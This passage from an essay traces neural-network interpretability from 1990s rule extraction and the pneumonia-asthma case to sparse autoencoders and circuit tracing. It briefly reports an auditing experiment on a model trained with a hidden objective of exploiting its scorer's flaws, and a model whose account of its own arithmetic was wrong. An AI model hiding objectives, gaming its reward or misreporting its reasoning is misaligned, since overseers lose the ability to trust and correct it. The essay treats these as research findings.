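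On the task of recognising promoters, the places where a cell starts to read a gene, the older method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. Towell and Shavlik's method produced fewer than the 14 rules they had started with, and these were about as accurate on new examples as the network itself. They also measured fidelity, how often the rules give the same answer as the network. On the training examples of their two DNA problems, it was 93% and 99%, but among the examples the network got wrong, it was only 31% and 10%. The rules therefore do not reproduce most of the network's mistakes, which helps someone who wants accurate rules but not a safety assessor who hopes to find those mistakes by reading them.

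### Questioning a network from outside

The M-of-N method works only on networks whose units already have names, and the units of ordinary networks have none. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, can have the network classify any input, and it grows a decision tree to match those classifications without examining the inside of the network.

A decision tree sorts an input by a series of questions. Ordinary tree programs run short of data towards the bottom, because each question divides the training examples into smaller groups. TREPAN can always make up more inputs that satisfy the earlier questions and ask the network to classify them, so it considers at least 1,000 before choosing each new question. The questions can have the M-of-N form too. To decide where to extend the tree next, the program computes

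reach × (1 − fidelity)

for each unfinished branch, where reach is the fraction of inputs that arrive there. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so the program extends that one first. It stops when each branch contains practically one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in these experiments.

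The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network correct | TREPAN tree correct | C4.5 tree correct | TREPAN's fidelity | Questions in TREPAN / C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
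| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

The trees were small and more accurate than those learned without a network, but they failed to reproduce many of the network's errors. On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples. There were only two possible answers, so one of them was right each time they disagreed. The network was 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so the network alone was right on about 8.65% of the test examples and the tree alone on about 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of the test examples, so the tree repeated its error on only about 3.75%, or 40% of the network's errors.

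TREPAN's made-up inputs are another weakness. The program draws each value separately from its range in the training data, so some inputs may combine values that never occur together. Some of the tree's few questions may then only help it match the network on inputs that nobody will give the network.

### Fidelity and brevity

Fidelity was one of several criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed for comparing rule-extraction methods. *Understanding the data* summarises these criteria as the expressive power of the rules, the translucency of the method and the quality of the rules. Translucency separates methods that use the network's weights, such as M-of-N, from those that use only its outputs, such as TREPAN. Quality has four parts. Accuracy is how often the rules are right on new examples, and fidelity is how often they agree with the network. Consistency means that networks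 trained separately on the same task yield rules that classify new examples alike. Comprehensibility is usually measured by counting rules and conditions, which is easy to do but does not show that anyone understood the rules.

Fidelity to the network conflicts with readability. A complete copy of the network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, while a single rule is easy to read but misses most of what the network does. Craven and Shavlik let the user choose the balance by limiting the tree's size, and warned that in some domains only a very large tree would describe a network faithfully. The conflict remained a quarter of a century later. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presented one method that reproduces the decision boundaries of the hidden layers exactly and another that gives the most compact trees. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc,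 Model Agnostic Methods* compared five rule extractors on eight measures and found insufficient evidence that any was better than the others.

Some researchers also wanted a guarantee that a rule was true of the network. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun checked proposed rules by passing ranges of values through a network, an early method related to formal verification. This method can provide the guarantee, but someone must still find rules short enough to be worth checking.

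*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applied M-of-N rules to deep networks one layer at a time. The last layer was often easy to describe, and rules using as few as 3 of 128 units reached 99% accuracy. For the layers in between, often no rule was both short and accurate. This is fairly strong evidence against rule extraction as a general way to explain deep networks, although the paper tested only one form of rule, applied to the network's own units.

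### The pneumonia patients

A mid-1990s medical project shows what people can learn from a readable model. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had 63 inputs, 8 hidden units and roughly 600 weights.

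In the main test, Cooper and colleagues counted how many of the patients each model rated safest had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, and hardly any of the differences were statistically significant.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the networks as the most accurate models in the project. It uses a different measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. On one set of patients, the network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher. So the accuracy the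 team would lose by rejecting the network depended on the data and the measure.

They rejected it because of something a different model had learned. Rich Caruana, who trained the networks and later ran the overfitting experiments with polynomials, tells the story in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). A program that learned rules from the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting, the doctors said they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals treat them as high-risk and often send them directly to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia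 patients.

All the patients in the study had been in hospital, so the records showed how people fared with hospital treatment, but the project's purpose was to identify who could do without it. Doctors following a model that predicted the recorded deaths perfectly might have sent people with asthma home, where they would have been in much greater danger. A larger test set from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because it would have contained the same pattern.

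The team knew how to correct the network for asthma, such as by removing that input or retraining without those patients. They worried more about similar patterns they had not noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. Cooper and colleagues likewise mention that it is hard to inspect a trained network or add medical knowledge to it. The team therefore chose logistic regression for any clinical trial. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

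Nobody demonstrated at the time that the network had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and his colleagues assumed it had because a less accurate program had found it. The doctors attributed the pattern to treatment, which is plausible, but the project did not test that explanation separately. Cooper and colleagues' rule sets contained 204 rules on average, so noticing a dangerous one took some luck.

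In a better-known story, a network trained to detect tanks in photographs learned instead to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story has many versions, and nobody has confirmed that the experiment took place.

### Models that are readable from the start

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a model that needs no rule extraction. It computes the log odds of death, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum:

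log odds = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that depends on one input, such as age, and training determines its shape. Each fᵢⱼ depends on two inputs together. The pneumonia model had 46 one-input terms and 10 two-input terms, and a doctor can look at a graph of each.

The constant b corresponds to the average risk of 10.86%, or log odds of about −2.1. Being under 50 lowers the score by roughly 0.27, and being 86 raises it by 0.35. With all other terms at zero, the risk is 8.5% for the younger patient and 14.7% for the older one. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which brings the average risk to about 25%.

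| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Readable model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Readable model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On these data, making the model readable barely reduced its accuracy. The graphs also showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got care earlier. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the database had stored every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, meaning normal. An expert can redraw or remove a faulty curve without retraining the rest of the model.

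Whether a curve is faulty depends on what it is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs should keep the asthma term, because people with asthma do die less often under current treatment, but a doctor deciding whom to admit should not use it. He also advises against deleting such variables, because other inputs, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information, and the pattern would then be harder to see. Caruana (2022) still used the pneumonia data to argue against using black-box models.

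In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued more generally that people should use readable models for decisions with serious consequences, instead of explaining unreadable ones. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with a network would make the network unnecessary. One that agreed 90% of the time would be wrong about one answer in ten, and the user could not tell which. The errors that TREPAN's tree failed to reproduce support her argument.

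The approach works best when there are few inputs and each means something by itself. The model for returns to hospital used 3,956 inputs and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Showing a few terms would not help with pictures, because a graph of risk against the brightness of one pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin's alternative does not yet exist for large language models, because no one has built a readable model that writes text as well as they do.

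### Finding features inside a network

Researchers have therefore mostly given up on replacing a whole deep network with rules. Those working on mechanistic interpretability look for the internal features and computations that produce a network's behaviour, much as Pomerleau did when he drew the weights of ALVINN's hidden units. Simon and colleagues hope mechanistic interpretability will develop together with their learning mechanics.

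The first obstacle is that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of all the units' activities. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates the activity x by a sum of directions d from a large dictionary,

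x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the strengths f cannot be negative. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features are active at once.

Suppose two units represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the units' activities are −0.5 and 0.87, the second feature alone can explain them, with strengths of 0, 1 and 0. Because the three directions add up to zero, adding 2 to each strength leaves the activities unchanged, so strengths of 2, 3 and 2 fit equally well. The penalty is the sum of the strengths, which is 1 for the first explanation and 7 for the second, so minimizing it during training selects the explanation with one feature.

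In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced answers identifying itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affected the model's behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

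By the standards of 1995, these dictionaries were readable but incomplete. They left up to 35% of the variance in the layer's activity unexplained. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. OpenAI tested fidelity more directly the same year with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When researchers replaced the activity of one layer with the dictionary's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

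### Following one answer through a model

A list of active features does not explain how the model got from a question to its answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for working that out. The researchers replace part of the model's layers with a large set of sparse features trained to produce the same outputs. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and draw the result as a graph.

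When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such interventions are a stricter test than TREPAN's agreement count because they test a claim about what caused an answer.

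But agreement was much lower than in the 1990s. In a test model with 18 layers, the version with replaced parts chose the same next token as the original about half the time, while TREPAN's worst fidelity was 85.7%. Agreement was easier for TREPAN because it chose between only two classes, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. For a single prompt, the researchers can restore exact agreement by adding back whatever the replacement got wrong at each layer, but the graph's final answer then depends partly on corrections that have no interpretation.

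The graphs also leave out part of the computation. They take as given the model's attention, which controls how much each earlier token influences the current one, so they cannot show why the model attended to one word and ignored another. The researchers reported gaining satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method's true coverage may be lower, since people tend to try prompts they expect to understand.

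### Whether explanations predict failures

Circuit tracing did produce one useful explanation of a failure. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features lead the model to decline questions about people, and features for familiar names suppress those features. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names on a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model made up a chess career for him. This suggests that a model is likely to invent facts when it recognises a person's name but knows little about them. An engineer can test that prediction without looking inside the model again.

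Other results were discouraging. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect users' harmful intentions from a model's internal activity. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum trained on labelled examples, did this almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Detectors built from a few dictionary features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Another group compared the two approaches on 113 data sets, including cases with few or wrongly labelled examples, and found that the features did not consistently do better. These results weaken the claim that dictionary features are the natural units of a model's computation, although a probe does not explain how the model works either.

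The features also vary between training runs. In early 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting values, and only about 30% of the features were the same. In 2026 Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real models, dictionaries with partly random directions or activity scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests of interpretability. The fact that a feature looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and interventions such as the swap of Texas for California provide much better evidence.

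An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 came closer to the assessor's situation. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four other teams tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model from outside, as TREPAN would have done. The successful teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals, so the result does not show how much interpretability helped them. Unlike the pneumonia researchers, they also knew that there was something to find.

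In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published work on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. An explanation in words would be easier to understand than a graph of features, but it could cover only the part of the computation that the model can report. Researchers using circuit tracing had already found a case where a model's report was wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the standard method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

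## Whether the questions were neglected or too hard

Towell and Shavlik published a method for extracting rules from trained neural networks in 1993, and Anthropic published circuit tracing in 2025, yet nobody can interpret the whole of a large network. Most of the other questions from the early 1990s have stayed open just as long. There are four main explanations for why they stayed open, and each leads to different expectations about future progress.

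If researchers simply left the subject, work should have stalled in the late 1990s and resumed on every question once people and money returned after 2012. If computers and data sets were too small, the answers should have come from experiments that only large machines could run. If the field rewarded performance over understanding, we should find that researchers answered only the questions whose answers raised test scores, however much funding was available. If the questions were hard, or the networks kept changing, some questions should have stayed open despite well-funded attempts to answer them, and answers that held for small networks should have failed for large ones.

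### Support vector machines and the fear of local minima

The method that displaced networks came from people who were building them. Isabelle Guyon, in *Data Mining History*, recalls that when she worked in Jackel's group at Bell Laboratories, everybody was working on multilayer networks. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, who had helped build the zip-code network, was making special hardware for them. Guyon shared an office with Vapnik and had heated discussions with him about an algorithm he had invented in the 1960s, which separates two classes with the flat boundary farthest from the nearest examples. In 1991, three months before the couple moved to Berkeley, Boser decided to program it.

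After some early success, Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs, so that the boundary could curve. A picture of 16 by 16 points has 256 inputs, which give 32,896 products of two inputs, counting squares. Guyon proposed the kernel trick, which avoids computing them. For two inputs,

(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)² = x₁²x₁′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ + x₂²x₂′²

The right-hand side compares the products in two examples, x and x′, but the left-hand side can be computed from the original inputs alone. With 256 inputs, the program does 256 multiplications, adds up the results and squares the total. This trick also dated from the 1960s, and Vapnik resisted it at first because its inventors had belonged to a rival team at his institute.

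A support vector machine minimises a convex error function, which has no poor local minima. Researchers interviewed for *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) remembered how much convexity came to matter. One pioneer of deep learning in France said that supporters of support vector machines always had the same objection to papers on neural networks, that the networks were not convex. In 2007, after NIPS had refused their papers, LeCun and his allies held their own meeting at a nearby hotel, where LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

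These are the memories of people who took part in the dispute. If they are right, researchers left neural networks partly because Breiman's question about local minima was still open. They moved to a method for which the question did not arise, which left fewer people to answer it.

### How far researchers left

*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) gives the most specific evidence of the decline. It reports that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" or "variational methods" were more likely to be. The paper gives no figures, and the correlation alone does not show prejudice. Reviewers may have disliked networks, but the submissions may also have been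 weaker because the strongest researchers had moved on.

Other accounts agree that the decline was steep. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, still updates his notes on the subject, *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001). He recalls networks "virtually disappearing" from the NIPS proceedings. He felt very old-fashioned including them in a course in 2008 and dropped them the next year. The blog post *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011) noted four sessions on networks at another leading conference and the return of the "once disreputable" word "neural".

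Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. This wider decline in AI's popularity does little to explain why the questions about neural networks stayed open, because it mainly affected expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human experts. Computer scientists of the mid-1990s still saw neural networks as new and exciting.

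The theory of generalisation continued to develop while neural networks were unpopular, and many of the researchers who left networks went on studying it in other methods. *The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm* (Shalizi, 2023) dates the formation of statistical learning to about 1985–2000, which includes the years when networks lost favour. The end of that period produced PAC-Bayes bounds and some of the work on boosting, a method that combines many weak rules and often predicts well after fitting its training data perfectly. Researchers later applied both lines of work to deep networks.

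Few people had ever worked on the reliability questions. Lloyd's Register began its project in the middle of the decline, and Kurd and Kelly started even later. Safety assessors did not follow trends at NIPS, so the fact that researchers there moved away from neural networks cannot explain much of the assessors' slow progress.

### What larger computers and data sets changed

In the 2012 lecture where he showed the bet between Jackel and Vapnik, Hinton rejected the popular explanation of the decline, which was that backpropagation could not make use of several hidden layers. He blamed practical limits rather than theoretical ones. He said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small, and that the starting weights had usually been too small, so gradients shrank toward zero in deep networks.

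The growth of data sets fits his account. Cardon and colleagues trace it from the 9,298 zip-code digits of 1989 to the 60,000 labelled digits of MNIST and the 14 million pictures of ImageNet, about 1,500 times as many as in 1989. This growth also made support vector machines harder to use, because they compare examples in pairs. The 7,291 training digits from Buffalo form about 27 million pairs, while 1.2 million ImageNet pictures form about 720 billion.

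Simard and colleagues had found similar evidence nine years before Hinton's lecture. Their computers were about 30 times as fast as those of eight years earlier, so they could make hundreds of passes through the data. They also enlarged the training set by distorting the digits. Their program moved each point of a picture in a random direction and smoothed the movements so that neighbouring points moved together, much as a wobbling hand bends a stroke. The table gives their error rates on 10,000 test digits from MNIST.

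| Network | No distortion | Shifts, rotations and skews | Elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 800 hidden units | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Shared weights | – | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The best support vector machine in the comparison by Simard and his colleagues had an error rate of 0.6%. They wrote that research on neural networks had slowed because people thought training them required "arcane black magic", and that some of the old tricks may have arisen because computers were slow. Simard had worked in the same department as LeCun, so he was not neutral either, but he and his colleagues supported their opinion with measurements.

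Hinton's account has two weaknesses besides his being a party to the dispute. First, his list includes things that did not depend on hardware. Better starting weights needed a few lines of algebra, and data sets stayed small partly because people saw no use for larger ones. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that in 2007 a mentor told Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet, "I think you've taken this idea way too far."

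The other weakness, which matters more here, is that Hinton explained why networks lost to their rivals, not why people could not explain the networks they had. Explaining those networks did not always require a large computer. The fully connected network of Simard and colleagues had 841 inputs, and therefore about 680,000 weights, and was trained on 50,000 pictures. They used no weight decay, because they had found that it did not help, and the network still classified 98.4% of the test digits correctly without any distorted examples. This was a clear example of Breiman's puzzle in 2003, but they treated the result as a baseline and moved on to the better network.

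Slow computers did keep some experiments from revealing the puzzle. Lawrence and colleagues could not train even small networks to a perfect fit in 1996, so they could not study why a perfect fit does no harm. The decline in calibration with depth and the scaling laws could also be observed only in networks that nobody could train in 1990.

Faster machines explain little of the progress in verification. A prover that tried every combination of units being on or off would take twice as long for each extra unit, so on a computer a thousand times faster it could handle only about ten more units. The advance from a handful of hidden units in 2010 to 300 in 2017 must have come more from better methods.

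### What the field rewarded

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argue that authors and reviewers had come to accept strong results as an excuse for weak explanations. One of their examples is batch normalisation, a method that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", without defining how to measure this, and a later paper called the explanation well known. They also cite language models, where a series of published improvements credited to new network designs turned out to come from more careful tuning of settings such as the step size. When researchers tuned all the designs equally well, Long Short-Term Memory, which had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

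The same incentives could also harm theory. An experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. The paper that introduced Adam contains a convergence theorem for convex problems, although Adam is mainly used to train neural networks, which is not a convex problem. Others later found the proof to be wrong, but people kept using Adam.

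Lipton and Steinhardt also object to using the word "generalisation" loosely. The word can mean good results on new examples from the same source, or good results in a hospital or on a road that the data did not cover. Someone who confuses the two will take a low test error as evidence of reliability, the mistake that worried the safety assessors of the 1990s.

Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts defended the field's existing habits by comparing research to stochastic gradient descent. That method estimates each step from a few examples, which makes it noisier than descent on the whole training set but usually faster, and a field that publishes hastily might also learn faster. The paper on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest introduced several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Still, waiting for those tests might have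 harmed the field more than it helped. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that this can happen, but reply that careful experiments on training helped make deep learning successful, and that better checks often take only a few days.

Both sides make reasonable points about how to write papers, but a few extra days of checks would not have answered Breiman's questions. Lipton and Steinhardt support their argument with selected examples, some from their own work, and call their account of the causes speculation. They also praise the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, which became famous without introducing a better network, so the incentives evidently left room for some work on understanding.

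Olson and colleagues found that over half of the papers accepted at NIPS and ICML in 2017 that mentioned neural networks in the title or abstract used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. All four are large collections of pictures with few wrong labels and equally common classes. Their test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a network can get the best score without being able to recognise a novel input. Concentrating on these collections made some questions easy to overlook, but it didn't prevent people from studying others, since the experiments on random labels and calibration used them too.

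The rewards did not always favour performance either. Breiman heard network users ask only about accuracy in 1994, but if the interviews by Cardon and colleagues are right, reviewers ten years later wanted convexity and proofs. This favoured theory, but mostly theory about models other than neural networks. The French pioneer recalled researchers comparing the elegance of their theorems and publishing thousands of papers on convex methods that failed on large data sets.

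### What moved when people and money returned

The years after 2012 provide a rough test of whether the questions had been neglected or were too hard, because the field gained researchers, computers and data at the same time. Progress came on several problems where someone could state precisely what to measure or prove. Work on overfitting moved quickly. Within about eight years, experimenters had shown that networks can memorise random labels, and theorists had worked out when linear models can fit noise without harming their predictions on new data. Programs that prove properties of networks began to handle networks of a useful size, and engineers learned to correct a network's confidence on familiar data.

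Difficulty explains the little progress on other questions better than neglect does. Some very well-funded laboratories worked on them, but nobody found out why training tends to reach simple solutions, or how to specify what a pedestrian looks like. More powerful density models were worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures than their designers expected, whereas they should have done better if small models had been the obstacle.

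A question can stay open without being hard, but some of these questions have independent evidence of difficulty. Verification is NP-complete, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that no practical test can establish a failure rate of one in a billion. There is no comparable proof that the behaviour of trained networks is hard to explain. Shalizi wondered in 2023 whether the error surface has a hidden structure that would make its good behaviour unsurprising, or whether such problems are much easier than people thought. A good idea might still settle that question quickly.

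The networks also changed while people were studying them. By the time theorists understood double descent in linear models, developers were training language models with a single pass over most of the training text. Pomerleau could draw all five of ALVINN's hidden units, but Anthropic's dictionaries for one layer of a language model had up to 34 million features.

In 2022 Shalizi listed three phenomena that researchers did not yet understand, two of them new since Breiman's list. The old one was that networks can generalise even though they are able to memorise random labels. The first new one was adversarial examples, in which a barely noticeable change to a picture makes a network give a different answer. The second was that networks can classify new pictures correctly from features that mean nothing to people, such as a few points at the edge. Shalizi added that it was unclear how far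 any of the three was peculiar to networks.

### Lost work and remembered work

If people had simply forgotten the earlier work, we would expect later researchers to have repeated it. Shalizi complains of this generally, and says he has heard even young professors credit a 2013 paper with the idea of representing words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts close together, although latent semantic indexing did this in the 1980s. Among Breiman's questions, the clearest case is the peak in double descent, which physicists had found by 1989 but most machine learning researchers learned of only after 2019.

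The work on reliability has a better record. Nalisnick and colleagues tested Bishop's 1994 proposal with deep density models. A 2020 paper on rule extraction applied the M-of-N rules of Towell and Shavlik to deep networks, and Caruana returned to his own pneumonia data after almost twenty years. In the first two cases, the old methods worked poorly on the new networks. Revisiting them showed where they failed, but earlier attention would not have made them succeed.

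One piece of reliability work, the confidential Lloyd's Register guidelines, was inaccessible from the start. The European aviation guidance of 2024 resembles them, but its authors may not have known about the earlier project, since people facing the same problem can arrive at the same checklist independently. These cases are too few to show how often later researchers overlooked earlier work, which would take a systematic study of citations.

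### How well the explanations fit each question

The table gives a judgement of how well each explanation accounts for the delay. It omits the effective number of parameters because MacKay had already published a formula for it when Breiman asked for one.

| Question | Researchers left | Computers and data too small | Rewards for performance | Hard, or networks changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why many weights need not cause overfitting | Well | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
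| Why training avoids poor local minima | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Well |
| When to stop training | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Well |
| Whether an input is novel | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Well |
| Whether anyone can verify a network | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Well |
| Whether anyone can explain its answers | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Well |

Overfitting is the strongest example of neglect, since researchers already had an important part of the answer and made rapid progress once they returned to it. The remaining question, why training finds simple solutions, is one of the harder ones. Fear of local minima helped drive researchers away, but the proofs that followed their return still cover only networks unlike those in use. The question of when to stop training lost some of its importance when developers began to set the length of training by their computing budget.

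Rewards are the hardest explanation to judge, because nobody can rerun the 1990s with different ones. The annual competition for neural network provers offers a partial comparison. It gives researchers a score to improve, and its problems soon included very large networks, which suggests that better rewards can speed up work on assurance. But the organisers must supply the properties to be proved, so the competition cannot reward anyone for finding a specification that nobody knows how to write.
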